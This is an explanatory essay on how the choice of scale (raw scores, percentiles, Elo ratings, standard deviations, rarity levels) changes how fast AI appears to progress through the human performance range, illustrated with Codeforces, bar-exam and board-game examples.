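# How percentiles, ratings and raw scores change the apparent speed of AI progress through the human range

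## What depends on the scale and what does not

Researchers often measure artificial intelligence (AI) against people, comparing a chess program with club players and champions, or a language model's exam answers with those of students and specialists. In many skills AI has gone from worse than a beginner to better than the best human, and people cite how long this took when they argue about how quickly AI will pass humans in other skills. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) asked how long AI would take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's, and looked for an answer in chess, where AI took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion.

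A crossing is AI's passage from a low level of human performance at a skill to a high one. Its length is the time between the dates when AI passed the two levels. These levels are the reference points, and the span between them is the human range for that skill. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a small example. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and a person or program gets five guesses at the category of each. The reference points were an untrained human and a trained one. Programs needed more than 14 years to match the untrained human, and three more to match the trained one.

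How long AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on the reference points chosen. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives two durations for the board game Go. AI took twenty years to go from losing to children who played under a heavy handicap to beating a world champion, but only six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating that champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) starts from the human beginner and gives more than thirty years. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different intervals. Even people who agree on the reference points and dates can still draw very different curves if they use different scales.

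Those curves most often plot raw scores, percentiles or ratings. A raw score is the direct result of a test, such as six right answers out of ten. A percentile is the share of a stated group of people whom a performance beats. A child at the 75th percentile for height, for example, is taller than 75 in 100 children of that age. A rating comes from wins and losses. Statisticians fit Elo ratings, which chess clubs use, so that a given gap always predicts the same result. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64% against the opponent, whether the two are novices or masters. One improvement in a program might add two right answers, thirty percentile points and 200 rating points. The next might add the same number of right answers and rating points but only five percentile points.

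### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone can measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how one can change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose.

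On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. The Mohs scale grades minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but any other ten increasing numbers would work as well. A monotone transformation relabels values in a way that keeps their order but may change the distances between them. Examples include taking logarithms and squaring positive numbers.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Converting one such scale to another involves only multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in °F = 1.8 × °C + 32. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86°F. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since 68 is not twice 50.

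A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense and only the unit can be changed. Length and weight are on ratio scales. Stevens put calendar dates on an interval scale and periods of time on a ratio scale, so a six-year crossing of the human range took twice as long as a three-year one, even if nobody knows which differences in skill are equal.

(Stevens's remaining type, the nominal scale, covers numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Some physicists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts, denied that naming or even ordering things deserves to count as measurement at all.)

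Stevens also offered a quick check. If a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale. Exam marks that a college uses only to rank applicants are one example, because squaring them leaves the ranking unchanged. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should compute averages on them. He did not want to ban the practice, because it often led to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

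### How temperature came by its even degrees

Making temperature an interval scale took about a century of work, because printing evenly spaced marks on a glass tube was not enough. Hasok Chang reconstructed that work in his book *Inventing Temperature*, and Granados Mateo (2026) retells it in *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

To measure temperature, scientists first needed fixed points, which serve as reference points for heat. In 1776 the boiling points marked on the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, and the Royal Society appointed a committee to resolve the discrepancy. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. The steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, turned out to be a more stable fixed point than the water itself.

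Fixed points do not determine the spacing between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, reproduces a comparison of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling. When the mercury thermometer reads 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol one reads 22, 44 and 70, and the water one reads 5, 26 and 57. If a pot warms by 25 degrees every ten minutes on the mercury thermometer, it warms by 5, 21, 31 and then 43 degrees on the water thermometer. The heating is steady on one instrument and accelerates on the other, although their readings between freezing and boiling are monotone transformations of each other.

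To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would already have to know the temperature. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact of the matter until scientists picked a standard fluid. Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist of the 1840s, used a more modest test, which was whether thermometers of the same kind gave the same reading in the same situation. Mercury thermometers failed this test. Where an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with different glass, read 354°C. Air thermometers at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. As Granados Mateo stresses, this showed that air was more consistent than its rivals, not that its readings were correct. The deeper justification came when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines, and experiments then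 tied his definition to real gas thermometers.

AI tests have reference points but no counterpart to Kelvin's theory, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure fills the gap. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements by Stevens's types. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal. Training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales, but none of them measures skill. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from an item response model, a statistical model that infers ability and question difficulty together from who answered which questions correctly.

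Even that example is disputed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some researchers accept such scores as interval or ratio measures, because "twice the odds of a right answer" is a meaningful statement. Others reply that any monotone transformation of the fitted abilities yields an equally valid model. The odds of a right answer are a real quantity, but the data don't require us to treat equal steps in those odds as equal steps in ability. It seems safest to treat a skill score as ordinal until someone shows that it is more, and to ask how much we can still conclude.

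### What survives a relabelling

Quite a lot, as it happens. If only the order of the scores is trustworthy, then any monotone transformation of them is as good as the original, and a conclusion deserves belief only if it comes out the same on all of them. Three things pass:

- who is ahead
- the date on which AI passed a fixed reference point
- the time between two observed passings

The apparent speed of AI progress depends on the scale. So do the share of the human range that AI has covered, the size of a jump, acceleration, and any date predicted by extending the curve.

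Let x be the AI's score, h the score of the human reference point, and f the relabelling. Because f keeps the order of scores, f(x) is at least f(h) exactly when x is at least h. So the AI first reaches the reference point on the same date on both scales, and the time between two such dates is also the same. But a gain from x₁ to x₂ becomes f(x₂) − f(x₁), whose size depends on how steep f is between those scores. Acceleration on the new scale is f′(x)·x″ + f″(x)·(x′)². Because of the second term, a curved relabelling can create acceleration or a slowdown where the original scale had none.

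In an invented board game without draws, about 30,000 players have ratings that follow a bell curve centred on 1500, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 200. The champion is rated 2300. An AI gets a new rating every 1 January for five years. The table lists each result as a rating, as a percentile of the players, and as the odds that the AI beats the median player. The odds come from the Elo formula, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

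| Year | Rating | Gain | Percentile | Gain | Odds against the median player | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | | 50 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 1700 | 200 | 84.1 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1900 | 200 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2100 | 200 | 99.87 | 2.1 | 31.6 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 2300 | 200 | 99.997 | 0.13 | 100 | 68.4 |

The AI improves steadily in ratings, surges and then stalls in percentiles, and accelerates every year in odds. Any one of these columns is enough to compute the other two, and in all three the AI takes four years to go from matching the median player in year 1 to matching the champion in year 5.

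Other statements about the same game depend on the scale. By the third result, the AI had covered half of the range from median player to champion in ratings, 95% of it in percentiles and 9% in odds. The biggest yearly jump came in the first year in percentiles and in the last year in odds. A forecaster in year 3 who extended the latest yearly gain would have expected the AI to reach the champion's level in two years using ratings, two months using percentiles and thirteen years using odds. The rating forecast is correct because the example assumes equal yearly gains in rating, so its accuracy is not evidence that ratings are the better scale.

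Most of these statements would be safe to make if skill were measured on an interval scale. Such a scale can be changed only by multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, which doesn't affect the share of the range, the relative size of two jumps or a straight-line forecast.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to build something close to such a scale from human performance. They object that "human level" usually means the level of whichever people were easy to recruit. They propose to grade each test question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, which they estimate from existing test data with the help of language models. The grade is the negative logarithm of that share. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that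 one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They treat the result as a ratio scale.

The complaint about samples is sound, and it concerns more than labels, because the median graduate student and the median human are different reference points, which AI passes on different dates. The proposed unit also has a plain meaning, unlike the units of most tests. But equal steps on this scale are equal steps in rarity, which may not be equal steps in skill. Applying the same formula to the share of invented players who are at least as strong as the AI gives 0.3, 0.8, 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5. These gains grow each year, even though the numbers are calculated directly from the percentile column, where the gains shrink.

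The rule applies only to relabellings of one set of results, and a new test produces a new set. Two maths exams can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Perrier counts this among the obstacles to any theory of AI measurement, since a system that excels at some tasks and lags at others may have no single rank. A relabelling must also keep different values distinct. Rounding the percentiles in the table to whole numbers turns both the fourth and fifth results into 100, which hides when the AI caught the champion.

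### Two exceptions

Interpolated dates depend on the scale. Suppose the reference point is an expert rated 1800. On every scale, the AI was below that level on 1 January of year 2 and above it a year later. To estimate the day it passed the expert, one has to draw a line between the two results. A straight line puts that day at the start of July if drawn in ratings, in mid-May if drawn in odds, and in early September if drawn in percentiles.

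Four months of disagreement may be tolerable, but the disagreement grows much larger with sparser data. If only the first and last of the five results had survived, a straight line between them would put the passing about ten weeks after the first result in odds, eighteen months after it in ratings, and almost three and a half years after it in percentiles. Stevens had called linear interpolation on an ordinal scale "wholly out of bounds", because it assumes that the scale's steps are even, which is what is in doubt.

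It is more honest to report the two results on either side of each level. In the example, the AI passed the expert between years 2 and 3 and reached the champion's level between years 4 and 5, so it took between one and three years to get from one to the other. That range is wide, but it is the same on every scale.

Less obviously, the scale also affects when an AI overtakes the average human. Suppose a researcher recruits three human players, with ratings of 1500, 1600 and 2300. Their average rating is 1800, which the AI passed between its second and third results. Their average percentile is 73, which it passed between the first and second. Their average odds against the median player are about 34 to 1, which it passed only between the fourth and fifth. The average falls at a different point on each scale because the strongest player's lead is very large in odds but modest in percentiles,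 not because of any interpolation between results. The median of the three is the same player on all three scales, the one rated 1600, and the AI passed that player between its first and second results.

Economists have debated the same point in research on happiness, where surveys ask people to choose among answers such as "not too happy" and "pretty happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed that relabelling the scale can reverse which of two groups is happier on average, and that the data in nine prominent areas of happiness research do not meet the conditions that would rule this out. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, argued in reply that researchers should compare medians, whose order no monotone transformation can reverse, and that the conclusions of the nine studies hold when read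 as claims about medians.

Changing the scale can reverse which of two groups has the higher average unless one group does at least as well as the other at every level of the scale, a condition statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. When a single AI score is compared with a group of people, this condition holds only if the AI does at least as well as everyone in the group or no better than anyone in it. Otherwise, "better than the average human" can be true on one scale and false on another.

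Human baselines for AI tests are often averages of this kind. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists average about 70%, according to Romero and colleagues. A researcher may fix that 70% as a reference point and date when AI passes it, as with any other score. But calling it the level of the average specialist is a problem, because an average taken on another scale could correspond to a different share of right answers. A median avoids this problem if it is an actual person's score. With an even number of people, that means using one of the two middle scores, because the point halfway between them is another interpolation.

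## Reading a percentile: crowding in the middle, compression at the top

The median of a group is its 50th percentile, and many other reference points for AI are percentiles too, such as the top tenth of exam candidates or the top 1% of players. Percentiles are popular because most people understand them and they run from 0 to 100 for every skill. But in most skills, people crowd near the middle and thin out towards the ends, so a small gain in skill takes an AI past a great many people near the middle but very few near the top.

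### What a standard deviation is worth

Suppose that skill in some population follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ. A performer who scores x stands z = (x − μ)/σ standard deviations above the average. That performer's percentile is

P = 100 × Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the share of the area under the bell to the left of z. The slope of this cumulative curve at any point is the height of the bell there, so near z a small gain brings percentile points at the rate of

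dP/dz = 39.9 × e^(−z²/2)

per standard deviation. That is 40 points at the average, 24 at one standard deviation above it, 5.4 at two and 0.4 at three. Over whole steps, the first three standard deviations above the median are worth 34, 14 and 2 points, which is why the AI in the invented board game seemed to stall.

The same thing happens in reverse below the median. An AI that starts three standard deviations below the average and gains half a standard deviation a year takes four years to get from the 0.1th percentile to the 16th, four more to reach the 84th, and another four to reach the 99.9th. Someone tracking only the percentile would see a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau, although the AI improved at the same pace throughout.

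The table uses the inverse of Φ to convert five common percentiles back to standard deviations. Its last two columns follow two imaginary AIs that start at the median, one gaining half a standard deviation a year and the other ten percentile points a year.

| Level | People at or above it | Standard deviations above average | Years to reach it, at half a standard deviation a year | Years to reach it, at ten percentile points a year |
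|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 6.2 | 4.99 |
| 99.9999th percentile | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 9.5 | 5.00 |

The AI with the steady percentile gain improves strangely fast at the end. It takes four years to gain the first 1.28 standard deviations and one year to gain the next 3.47. It goes from the one-in-a-thousand level to the one-in-a-million level in less than four days. A forecaster who extends a straight line through percentiles is assuming something like this, usually without noticing.

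### Two gains on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests and gives each participant a rating similar to Elo. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tested their models on simulations of 12 of its harder contests, from December 2023 and 2024. They ranked each model's total score against the human participants' scores, then estimated the rating that best explained those ranks. The percentiles compare that rating with the ratings of active participants on Codeforces's leaderboard.

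GPT-4o, a language model without special training in reasoning, got a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile. o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, got 1673, in the 89th percentile. An early version of its successor, o3, got 2724, in the 99.8th. From GPT-4o to o1, the rating rose by 865 points and the percentile by 78 points. From o1 to o3, the rating rose by more, 1,051 points, but the percentile rose by only 10.8 points.

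Two other steps show the contrast more clearly because their rating gains were similar. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, the rating rose by 450 points and the percentile went from 11 to 62. From o1-ioi, a version of o1 tuned for contests, to o3, the rating rose by 510 points and the percentile went from 98 to 99.8. The first step looks much larger in percentiles, even though its rating gain was slightly smaller.

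The simulation differed from a real contest. The researchers gave o3 ten attempts at each problem, for instance, and estimated its speed from that of human contestants. These differences affect how far the 2724 rating can be trusted, but the percentile leaves little room above o3 either way. By the researchers' estimate, o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active participants, and the best people were still much stronger. All the distance between o3 and those people lies within the last 0.2 percentile points, so a percentile chart would not visibly show AI catching up with them. By late 2026 AI is at or beyond the level of the best human contestants. As early as September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the winning human team.

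### The rungs of "Levels of AGI"

Percentiles also define levels in a widely used scale of AI capability, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th, and an Exceptional one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms 100% of humans. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English.

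If skill follows a bell curve, we can use the table above to convert these levels into distances. Competent is at the mean, Expert is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and Exceptional is 2.33 above it, so the step from Competent to Expert is nearly a quarter longer than the step from Expert to Exceptional. Emerging has no percentile, so nobody can compute how far it is below Competent.

Superhuman has no fixed place either, because the best performer in a large group tends to be further above average than the best in a small one. The best of N people is roughly at the level that one person in N reaches. That is 3.1 standard deviations above average in a group of a thousand, 4.8 in a group of a million and 6.3 in a group of eight billion. An AI gaining half a standard deviation a year would go from Competent to Expert in 2.6 years and from Expert to Exceptional in 2.1. Going from Exceptional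 to Superhuman would then take a year and a half, five years or eight years, depending on which of the three groups the AI is compared with. The number of people who have tried a skill does vary this widely. Many adults write English, but few have tried to predict the shape of a protein, the task at which Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as Superhuman.

Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and they suggest that progress may speed up for an AI that can learn new skills. But the times between levels would be unequal even if progress never sped up. The top levels are also very broad. The Exceptional level starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and extends at least as far as the world champion, since their examples include Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat world champions at chess and Go.

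*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, gives the framework only partial marks on one criterion because its mapping from percentiles to levels needs more specification. People still use the levels. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Competent as its meaning of AGI, but describes it as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Taken literally, that is a much lower bar for some skills. In programming, for example, it lowers the bar from the median programmer, who is competent, to the median human, who cannot program.

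### One exam score, four percentiles

An AI's percentile can depend more on the comparison group than on the AI's performance. OpenAI's o1-ioi was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but at the 49th in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for each country's best school-age programmers. The problems and rules also differed, so the comparison group was not the only reason for the gap. A cleaner example compares the same score on the same exam with different groups of people.

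In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which has a maximum of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 297, while OpenAI reported 298. In most states that use the exam, the passing score is 270 or lower.

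The score was well documented, but the percentile was not. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The nearest match was a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, where a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. February is an odd month to choose because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

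Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups. For everyone who sat the July exam, he used an Illinois chart from 2018. He had no chart for first-time candidates, so he built a distribution. Official data gave their average on the multiple-choice half as 143.8, which he doubled to 287.6 for the whole exam because the examiners scale the essays to match. He assumed a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, since for a given average only one standard deviation puts the right share of candidates below the pass mark. For qualified lawyers, he took the same curve and removed everyone below 270.

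The table gives his percentiles for five scores. GPT-4's is just below the second row.

| Score | February candidates | July candidates | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 320 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| 340 | above 99 | 99 | 93 | 90 |
| 360 | above 99 | above 99 | 98 | 97 |

Martínez estimates that GPT-4's own score falls at the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-timers. Among those who passed, his abstract puts it at the 48th percentile and his results section at the 45th. The 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, and the 45th fits the arithmetic better. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-timers, including the 31% who scored below 270. That leaves 31% that it beat among the 69% who passed, and 31 out of 69 is 45%.

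The median February candidate scored about 264 and the median July candidate about 282, a modest gap of 18 points, or roughly half a standard deviation on Martínez's curve. Near the middle of the range, half a standard deviation corresponds to about 20 percentile points. At a score of 360, the four columns give almost the same percentile, even though the groups are as far apart as before, because percentiles are compressed near the top.

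#### Essays and prompts

GPT-4's total score combined a strong multiple-choice result with a much weaker essay result. Martínez puts its multiple-choice score at the 79th percentile of first-timers and the 69th of those who passed. On the essays, which he considers closer to a lawyer's daily work, he puts it at the 42nd and 15th percentiles of the same groups. The 15th is a rough figure because he assumed that anyone with fewer than 135 points on the essays failed the whole exam. He calls this assumption implausible, since good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays.

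The essay score itself is uncertain. Two members of the original team graded the essays, using sample answers from successful candidates as a guide. Martínez objects that they had neither an official rubric nor training in bar exam grading, and that they initially knew whose essays they were reading. Katz and colleagues concede that they could not replicate the official process, but say they graded conservatively and outside reviewers gave marks at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th. Its total score would still be slightly above the first-timers' average.

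Martínez also reran the multiple-choice questions and got almost exactly the original accuracy, 75.6% against 75.7%. He then changed the instructions, and GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a carefully designed prompt. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. A careless reader who saw two such results a few months apart might mistake the gap of 34 percentile points for a year's progress, even though the model had not changed.

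#### The reply

According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used a comparison from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when law students had probably learned more. They also said their draft had focused on the score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote.

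These are reasons to think that GPT-4 did better than its score suggests, or that later candidates did worse. Neither accounts for the people resitting the exam in February. The 90th percentile may be accurate for that February, but it is hard to defend as a description of bar candidates in general.

The right comparison group depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that Martínez favoured first-time candidates, or only those who passed if the comparison is with actual lawyers. He estimated that by March 2023 GPT-4 had overtaken the median first-time candidate but had not quite reached the median new lawyer. A timeline that switches groups partway will get the duration wrong, even if both percentiles are accurate.

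### Repair by standard deviations

The obvious way to undo the compression is to convert each percentile back to standard deviations and plot those. The resulting scale has no ceiling at 100 and is less affected by a change of comparison group, because switching to a group with a lower average but the same spread shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the gains unchanged.

On the bar exam, the model behind ChatGPT before GPT-4 scored 213. GPT-4 scored about 84 points higher, a gain of 2.4 standard deviations of first-time candidates. OpenAI presented this as a gain of about 80 percentile points, but it comes to 67, 60 and 45 points in Martínez's three groups. The gain in standard deviations would be the same for any group with the same spread, whatever its average.

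However, the conversion assumes that the bell curve still fits far out in the tail, where there are few people to check it against. On Codeforces it does not. GPT-4o was at the 11th percentile and o1 at the 89th, equally far from the middle, so a bell curve through both is centred halfway between their ratings, at about 1240, with a standard deviation of about 353. On that curve, o3's rating of 2724 is 4.2 standard deviations above average, a level that one participant in 77,000 would reach. In fact, about one in 500 reached it.

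Converting o3's percentile puts it 2.9 standard deviations above average, while converting its rating puts it 4.2 standard deviations above. The first figure assumes a bell curve, and the second assumes that the rating scale is spaced correctly.

A curve that fits well in the middle can still be wrong at the top. The logistic curve is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has slightly fatter tails. With the same standard deviation, it puts the 90th percentile at 1.21 standard deviations above the median instead of 1.28, a difference too small to detect in most samples. But it puts the one-in-a-million level at 7.6 instead of 4.75. An AI that gains half a standard deviation a year would therefore take about fifteen years to get from the median to that level, instead of nine and a half.

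Martínez assumes a normal distribution partly because the makers of standardised tests aim for one. They can choose and scale their questions until the scores form a bell curve, which makes the conversion accurate for those scores. But this doesn't make a step from two to three standard deviations equal, in legal skill, to a step from zero to one.

### Repair by rarity

Another fix is to count the people who are still ahead, using the logarithmic scale that Romero and colleagues use for test questions. Performances at each level are ten times rarer than those at the level below, so a performance that one person in a million can match is at level 6. This scale stretches out the top of the range, where percentiles bunch up, and squeezes everything below the median into the first 0.3 of a level.

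The rarity scale, on which each level is ten times rarer than the last, stretches the top more than standard deviations do. On a bell curve, the step from level 1 to level 2 is 1.04 standard deviations, but the step from level 5 to level 6 is only 0.49. An AI that steadily gains half a standard deviation a year takes just over two years for the first step and about one for the second, so it appears to speed up. If the tail instead thins out exponentially, as the logistic curve's does, each level is the same distance in skill from the next. Choosing between the rarity scale and standard deviations therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

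The bet matters for the Codeforces results. The four scales do not even agree on which gain was the larger.

| Scale | GPT-4o to o1 | o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 865 | 1,051 |
| Percentile points | 78 | 10.8 |
| Standard deviations, from the percentile | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Rarity levels | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Progress slowed down according to the middle two rows and sped up according to the outer two. We can't tell from the percentiles alone which is right.

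#### How Romero and colleagues calibrate their levels

Romero and colleagues place questions on their scale by building on ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a scheme that rates questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each demand has levels from 0 to 5 and above, with written descriptions, and a language model assigns the levels to each question. The scheme's rule of thumb was that about a tenth as many people can cope with each level as with the one below. Romero and colleagues set out to check this rule against human results.

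The researchers collected text-only questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ICAR, a free set of cognitive tests. They knew what share of the people tested had answered each question correctly. None of those groups resembles the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate the share of all humans who would answer correctly. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds tested correctly answered a PISA question about a man's walking speed. The researchers gave the models this figure, the question and a description of the pupils, and asked for the percentage of all humans who would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. They used the logarithm of the answer as their measure of the question's difficulty.

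Language models thus supply both the demand level and the worldwide share. Only the success rate of the group that took the test was observed directly.

To check the adjustment, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and correlated very closely with the true rates. On TIMSS, where the questions and countries are more varied, they were off by 12 to 16 points, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83 with those of the full TIMSS sample, so the models seem to have made the ranking of questions less accurate on that test.

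The check is also much easier than the real task, because extrapolating from women who took ICAR to everyone who took it is a much smaller step than extrapolating from those test-takers to all of humanity. Most people in the main ICAR sample were students, about three-quarters lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. Nobody has worldwide results to check the second extrapolation against.

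Errors in the estimated share of people who can answer a question distort its level most at the top of the range, where a crossing ends. An estimate that is three percentage points too high barely changes the level of a question that half the world can answer, but if only 1% can answer it, the same error raises the estimate to 4% and lowers the level from 2 to 1.4. Direct data can't help much at this end. For example, one of the five sources tested only 189 people, too few to distinguish a question that one person in a thousand can answer from one that only one in a hundred thousand can.

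#### Levels of different sizes

The researchers used these estimates to measure how much rarer success becomes with each ADeLe level. For each kind of demand, they picked the questions where it was the main difficulty or tied for it, averaged the measured difficulty at each level, and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the base, the factor by which the share of successful people shrinks from one level to the next. If the rule of thumb held, every base would be 10.

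The bases differed widely. The base was about 32 for volume (how much work a question takes), about 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition (which includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge) and 5.1 for knowledge. It was about 1 for comprehension and for spatial reasoning, so correct answers were hardly any rarer on questions the language model had rated as more demanding. For reasoning about other people's minds, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were few hard examples.

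Moving up two levels in volume therefore takes an AI to questions that about a thousandth as many people can answer. In knowledge, about 1/26 as many people can answer them, and in comprehension the number barely changes. An AI that climbs one ADeLe level a year in all three is improving at different speeds by human standards. Romero and colleagues propose rescaling the levels with the new bases, moving some levels and writing harder questions. That would make the units match across abilities, as far as the worldwide estimates can be trusted.

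The simplest kind of rarity needs no such estimates to show an AI's own place among people. o3's place among the top 200 on Codeforces comes from a real leaderboard, and anyone can check how many people were on it. But this only works while some people are still ahead. Once an AI beats everyone in the group, its percentile stays at 100, and its position in standard deviations and its rarity level are undefined because the share of people ahead is zero. The AI may keep improving for years, but a scale made by counting people won't record it.

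## Reading a rating gain: what a fixed number of points means

An AI that has beaten every human can still play other programs, so its rating can keep rising after its percentile has stopped at 100. The result that a rating gap predicts comes from a formula. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the expected score, E, is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is 0.56, and E is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 91%.

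The odds, E/(1 − E), equal 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), so each 400 points added to the rating difference multiplies the odds by ten, and each 120 points about doubles them.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

Ratings are evenly spaced only in the logarithm of the odds, so equal rating gains add unequal amounts to the expected score. The first 400 points of a lead add 41 percentage points, the next 400 add 8, and the 400 after that add less than one. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400.

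### Linear and exponential at once

Elo's formula is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a strength S and sets A's odds of beating B at S_A/S_B. An Elo rating R converts exactly to a strength of S = 10^(R/400). Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and a player of strength zero would always lose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore treats strength as a true ratio scale of winning odds, although nobody can reach zero because many games break down if someone plays to lose.

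Suppose a program gains 40 rating points every year. Its rating graph is a straight line that rises 400 points a decade. Its strength grows by 26% a year, or tenfold a decade, so a graph of its strength is an exponential curve.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on AI that speeds up its own improvement, argues that chess progress has been roughly linear in Elo, which makes it exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord considers it unclear which description is better. He is responding to a common claim in other papers that AI has improved only linearly in chess but exponentially in some other fields.

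He is right, and the ambiguity goes further than his example. He calls strength the more fundamental of the two measures, but if we squared everyone's strength and put square roots in the formula, it would predict exactly the same results. The program above would then improve a hundredfold a decade. Its record shows only that each version should score about 56% against the previous year's version and 91% against the version from ten years before.

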